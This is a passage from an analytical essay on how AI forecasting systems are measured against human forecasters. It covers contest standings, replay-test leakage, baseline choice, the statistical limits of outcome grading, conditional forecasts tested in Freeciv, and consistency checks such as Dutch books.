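Metaculus also runs an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which bots compete against anyone who enters. In the summer 2025 Cup, which had 60 events, a bot from the British company ManticAI came eighth, ahead of several professionals (Booth, 2025, *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future*). In spring 2026 humans came first and second, and a system from the AI forecasting company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). The summer 2026 Cup was still running on 20 August, when a bot called laertes led with 661 points, a human was second with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places.

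These standings are weaker evidence of ability than the FutureEval scores, because the winner of a contest with many entrants and a few dozen questions is usually lucky as well as good. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cup to exhibition matches. A year earlier he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He attributes this mainly to how much research a model can do in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files.

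On 19 November Alexander cited ForecastBench and the Cup as evidence that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The FutureEval results published twelve days later are compatible with AI equaling top humans but don't support the claim that it beats them, at least when the humans are a team of professionals.

Alexander's claim is about specialised systems. He estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind those systems, and he expected the general models to match top humans by the end of 2026. In May, the models that Metaculus tested with a standard prompt were approaching the accuracy of the site's combined user forecast but were still far below the Pros.

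### Why Metaculus distrusts earlier claims of parity

Several teams had announced human-level forecasting before these live results, mostly based on replay tests. The AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, had a Brier score of 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Metaculus reviewed such results in *AI forecasting in 2026* and said it did not accept them as conclusive and wanted to see the systems in live tournaments.

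The AIA Forecaster made its forecasts after the questions had resolved, while the superforecasters made theirs before. A few leaked outcomes could account for the 0.003 gap between their scores. If a system knew the outcomes of 3% of typical questions and had no other advantage, its score would fall from 0.111 to about 0.108. No filter is known to catch every leak, so the doubt is reasonable even without proof that this happened. The live results of 2026 make the AIA result more believable, but they come from other systems on other questions.

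An earlier claim that a language model outperformed the human crowd also had a different weakness, because only the model's forecasts were statistically corrected. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, the model scored 0.0934 and the crowd 0.0952, where lower is better. The model's score included Platt scaling, which adjusts all of a forecaster's probabilities using a fitted curve, for example by moving overly cautious forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. Without it, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The researcher Danny Halawi then tried the model on other questions and could not reproduce the result.

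### Which humans are the standard

A reader of the October 2025 announcement by Bastani and colleagues thought it unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, because the median is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. Suppose three people give an event chances of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117. The median forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. The person who said 90% did better, but nobody could have known beforehand who would. Over many questions, errors that are too high and too low partly cancel.

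The date when AI caught up with human forecasters therefore depends on the standard used. The best model of 2024 matched the public's median forecast, so it was probably better than a typical member of the public. By the same reasoning, a system that matches the superforecasters' median forecast in 2026 is probably better than most superforecasters working alone. Cassi's system combines the forecasts of several models, however, so this isn't quite a comparison of one forecaster with many.

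A team whose members talk to each other is harder to beat than a median of separate forecasts, because they can correct one another's mistakes and share what they find. The FutureEval Pros come closest to such a team, and their discussions may have helped four of them individually beat every bot in summer 2026. Good Judgment has proposed going further, with an open competition in which teams could keep updating their forecasts until the event. The questions would come from public and private decision-makers.

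People who need a forecast may not be choosing between AI and the best human team. Alexander notes that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so without AI many people would ask one expert or nobody. People also often want to know what would happen if they took a particular step, and AI seems to be further behind on these conditional questions. In an FRI test about a year before Alexander's post, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and FRI was preparing a new test.

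## Whether grading by outcomes removes the limit set by human testers

Superforecasters are a useful standard while AI is catching up with them. To measure superhuman forecasting, a test has to keep working when no person can do as well as the model.

Grading by outcomes can, in principle, remove the limit set by human testers, because nobody has to know the answer in advance or be able to recognise a good forecast. Suppose the best human team gives every event in a set a 60% chance, while a model gives every event 85% for reasons that nobody on the team can follow. If 85% of the events happen, the model's Brier score is about 0.13 and the team's is 0.19. The lower score shows that the model was more accurate, and the tester doesn't have to understand why. Similarly, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) note in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that people can measure a superhuman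 chess program by whether it wins, although they can't judge its individual moves.

The argument that grading by outcomes removes the limit set by human testers holds for any question that somebody asks and that has a clear public answer. However, chance and time still restrict what any tester can learn from outcomes. Testers also choose the questions and the standard of comparison, and either choice could reintroduce the limit set by their own abilities.

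### Chance

Even a perfect forecaster, who always gives an event its true chance p, has an expected Brier score of p(1−p). This minimum comes from uncertainty in the event itself, so better testing can't lower it. Scores level off as forecasters approach it.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already close to this limit. They predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Astral Codex Ten quoted the prediction in July 2026, called it a great test case and expected a decisive answer within two years. If AI matches the best people and then stops improving, the prediction will look right.

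Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, argues that perfect reasoning about hard problems may be out of reach for any machine, because no amount of research can settle some uncertainties and because the possible combinations of evidence, explanations and decisions grow too fast to work through. But Pilditch considers it quite feasible for AI to reason better than people.

The limit also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose half of a set of events will happen and most people can't tell which, so they say 50% and score 0.25. If obscure public records show that half of the events have an 80% chance and the rest 20%, a forecaster who reads the records can expect to score 0.16. AI can read far more than a person in the same time, so it may go below the limit that people seem to face. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, from the forecasting company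 FutureSearch, describes forecasting as having "no clear upper bound on accuracy". Any set of questions does have a bound, but nobody knows where it is, because nobody observes p.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 1,499 questions, of which 29% resolved Yes. Forecasting 29% for every question would have scored about 0.207. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134. Only 0.013 of that came from poor calibration, a mismatch between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The other 0.121 combines irreducible uncertainty with failures to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which can't be separated using these data. Some of it was probably avoidable, because on 500 of the questions, breaking each one into smaller questions and researching those improved the score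 from 0.141 to 0.132. However, the extra research took place about two days later, so newer information may account for part of the gain.

A plateau in AI scores would be hard to interpret, because AI might have reached the limit of what can be predicted, or every system might be missing the same things.

### How many questions a comparison takes

Chance also makes it hard to tell two good forecasters apart. The following estimate comes from the Brier formula and is not a published result.

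Suppose one forecaster always gives the true chance p, and another is always too high by d. On each question, the second forecaster's score is worse by

d(2p + d − 2Y),

where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This difference averages d², and its standard deviation is 2d√(p(1−p)). Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by √n. The better forecaster's expected lead is therefore two standard errors when

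d² = 4d√(p(1−p)) / √n, which gives n = 16p(1−p) / d².

| True chance | Error of the other forecaster | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 points | 336 |
| 70% | 5 points | 1,344 |
| 70% | 2 points | 8,400 |
| 1% | 1 point | 1,584 |

Halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed, so forecasters become harder to rank as they improve. Even with this many questions, the observed lead will fall below two standard errors by chance about half the time. A tester needs about twice as many questions to detect the lead in 80% of tests.

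The last row of the table matters for forecasting disasters. A government may care a great deal whether the chance of a pandemic next year is 1% or 2%, but there will never be 1,584 comparable cases to check the forecast against.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but one event, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, can affect many answers at once. If questions come in groups of ten and the outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the number of questions needed in the first row rises from 336 to about 940. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters in several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that a single event can't determine the whole result.

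### Time

The timing of events also limits grading by outcomes, regardless of the testers' ability. A ten-year question takes ten years to grade, and replay tests only cover periods that have already passed.

Testers can get some results sooner by asking for forecasts at several dates, as ForecastBench does, and grading those for the earliest dates first. But a forecaster who is good at predicting the next month may not be good at predicting the next decade. Long-range questions are also less likely to be independent, since a war or a technological breakthrough at any point in the decade could affect all of them. Hundreds of ten-year questions may therefore provide much less evidence than hundreds of one-month questions.

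### Who chooses the questions

People decide what a forecasting test covers by writing its questions or the templates that generate them. Half of the 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues counted in ForecastBench's 2024 question bank came from ACLED, a database of political violence and protests. A model that foresees a scientific discovery gets no credit unless somebody thought to ask about it. Testers therefore limit which abilities a test covers, but unlike the limit set by an answer key, this one doesn't stop a model from scoring higher than the best person on each ability covered.

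AI can now write many of the questions itself. Bosse and colleagues gave AI agents 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and had them search the web and draft 14,073 questions. Other agents checked whether each question was clear, non-trivial and possible to resolve automatically. The team kept only questions with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499. One was whether New Zealand would formally recognise the State of Palestine by the end of 2025.

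AI also looked up the answers. Three Gemini 3 Pro agents researched each outcome, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a fourth opinion on the 131 questions where they disagreed. An expert resolved 100 of the questions by hand. The AI had given the wrong answer to two of these and had answered another two that it should have cancelled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

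An estimated 3.9% of the software-written questions needed cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. The interval for the estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the software may be no better than human writers. Expert forecasters accepted about 75% of a sample of the questions, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed.

Good Judgment got worse results in its own trials, where AI wrote ambiguous questions and assumed data existed when it didn't. Both findings can be true, because Bosse and colleagues discarded almost nine-tenths of their drafts.

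The hardest outcomes to establish are events that didn't happen and that few people would have reported if they had. One question was whether the US sanctions office would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to its list. The Gemini agents found no reports of this and resolved the question incorrectly. If a grader counts missing news as "No", it rewards forecasters for predicting what the press will cover, which isn't always what will happen.

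Grading errors also limit the best possible score. If 2% of the recorded answers are wrong, a forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0.02 instead of 0. That difference is small compared with today's scores. The problem would be more serious for questions whose outcomes only an AI could establish, because people couldn't check the grading, and the abilities of human testers would again limit what the benchmark could measure.

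### When AI sets the market price

ForecastBench uses the market price as a standard, which becomes a problem if AI traders make the market more accurate. Some AI traders are already active. One company founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, but that it had since run out of easy profits and other people's AI systems were competing for what was left.

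The scoring formula implies that a score can then stay the same while skill rises. Suppose two AI systems from different years are each tested on equally hard questions.

| | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Market's Brier score | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| System's Brier score | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Difference | −0.010 | −0.010 |

The later system is more accurate, but both systems get the same adjusted score because ForecastBench adds the same constant to each difference. If the best AI systems eventually set the price, none will be able to beat it by much, however good they are.

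The same effect could distort the comparison with superforecasters, because their market score depends on prices from July 2024 and the score of Cassi AI's system depends on prices from 2026. If prices became more accurate between those dates, Cassi's system is further ahead on market questions than the scores show. It is unclear whether prices did become more accurate.

Testers can remove this limit because it comes from the standard they chose. They could compare the Brier scores of an old system and a new one on the same questions, without using the market price. Dataset questions already avoid the problem because they have no market price.

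### What would have happened otherwise

No outcome fully shows what a policy changed, because the government either adopts the policy or doesn't, and nobody can observe what the other choice would have led to, however skilled the testers are.

A conditional question asks for the chance of one event if another happens, for example the chance of a recession if the Democrats win the next election. Testers can grade it only if the condition comes true, and even a correct answer may mislead people about cause. In Alexander's example, a bad economy makes the Democrats win and then continues. A forecaster would be right to expect a bad economy after a Democratic victory, even though the victory wouldn't have caused it.

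Experts who spoke to Alexander suggested separating cause from coincidence by making many conditional forecasts, one for each combination of relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but not for AI. But only one combination will occur, so the other 1,023 forecasts can't be graded against outcomes.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* limits causal forecasts to cases where one person will soon make a decision that is hard to reverse, and the forecaster has the full context. These conditions probably help because the decision then reveals little that the forecaster didn't already know. But the forecast for the rejected option still never resolves.

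After its disappointing test of conditional forecasts, FRI has turned to Freeciv, a game in which both options can happen. Players of this free strategy game, modelled on *Civilization*, build cities, develop technology and fight wars. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) let computer players compete for 60 turns, then gave forecasters a written report on the state of the game. The forecasters predicted, for example, how many cities a civilisation would have up to 210 turns later.

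For a causal question, the researchers copied the saved game, either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and let the new version run. All nine models they examined made forecasts closer, on average, to the outcome of the changed game once they knew about the change. In one control test, however, telling Claude Opus 4.5 about the new government worsened its Brier score from 0.169 to 0.360, while adding an "if" clause with no real change in it made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not just to the wording. But its forecasts became less accurate, so the test doesn't show that the model understood the effect of the change.

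Replaying the game could also reduce the problem of chance. Lee and colleagues propose running the same position many times with different random events and comparing the forecast with how often the predicted event occurs. By the formula above, 336 replays of one position would be enough to separate a correct forecast of 70% from one of 80%. The researchers can also produce as many rare events as they need. In one analysis, models named an amount of gold that they estimated a civilisation had only a 10% chance of falling below, but in the most distant forecasts, about half of the civilisations fell below it.

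Results from a game may not carry over to the real world. Freeciv's rules are fixed, and its computer players don't adapt as people would. Across 30 models, scores in the game had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 for those 150 turns ahead. Alexander argues that the game may still show how much harder causal questions are than ordinary ones, even if the real world is harder to forecast overall. That is plausible, but people would have to take it partly on trust, since the real world can't be rerun to check it. The game also has no useful human standard yet, because in a pilot with ten people, their combined forecast did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

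Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a model forecasts an 80% chance of famine and a government prevents the famine in response, the model gets a Brier score of 0.64, even though its forecast may have been right.

### Finding mistakes without outcomes

Fluri and colleagues proposed looking for contradictions in a model's answers when nobody can check whether the answers are correct. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 55% chance of not happening, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, because the two must add up to 100%. A person can see this without knowing which forecast is wrong or what will happen.

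Consistency checks find mistakes even in superhuman systems. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored chess positions in ways that can't affect who wins, and Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, sometimes changed its estimate drastically. They also tested forecasting. On simple pairs of opposite questions, GPT-4 seriously contradicted itself in 11% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 53%. On a harder check involving conditional probabilities, the figures were 59% and 69%. Complex checks may therefore still find mistakes after models have learned to pass simple ones.

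*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency by treating forecasts as betting odds. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. In the example above, someone could sell the model a $1 bet on the event for 60 cents and a $1 bet on its opposite for 55 cents. The seller collects $1.15 and pays out exactly $1, a guaranteed profit of 15 cents on $2 of bets, or 7.5 cents per dollar. This matches the smallest correction that would make the forecasts consistent, which is to lower each by 7.5 percentage points.

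Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's share prices. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Consistency clearly separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, but accuracy separated only 32. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar also used the method to test forecasts of share prices ten years ahead without waiting for the outcomes.

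But a consistent forecaster can still be useless. Someone who gives every event a 50% chance always passes the test of opposites. A wider set of checks would catch this, because if rain has a 50% chance and thunder has a 50% chance when it rains, the chance of both is 25%, not 50%. Even the widest set would not catch a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by 150%, which Andrews and Sarkar give as an example of a perfectly consistent but absurd forecast.

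How well consistency predicts accuracy depends on the check. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared ten checks with Brier scores on two sets of questions. For the rule in the rain example, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on one set and 0.71 on the other. For opposites it was 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the models that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, more accurate. All the checks together had a correlation of 0.62 with forecasting error on the first set. Errors on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.55, nearly as high, so consistency may partly reflect how capable a model is overall. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which can be used to test whether the relationship holds over several years.

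Making a model more accurate can also make it more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), by Andrews, cites research in which training on the outcomes of forecasts reduced contradictions, although the training didn't target them. But when Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues corrected a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved both consistency and accuracy by training a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise them together. On ForecastBench questions, this removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. An untrained model given the same job would have looked better without the outcomes, because it removed all of the measured inconsistency, but it made the Brier score 4% worse.
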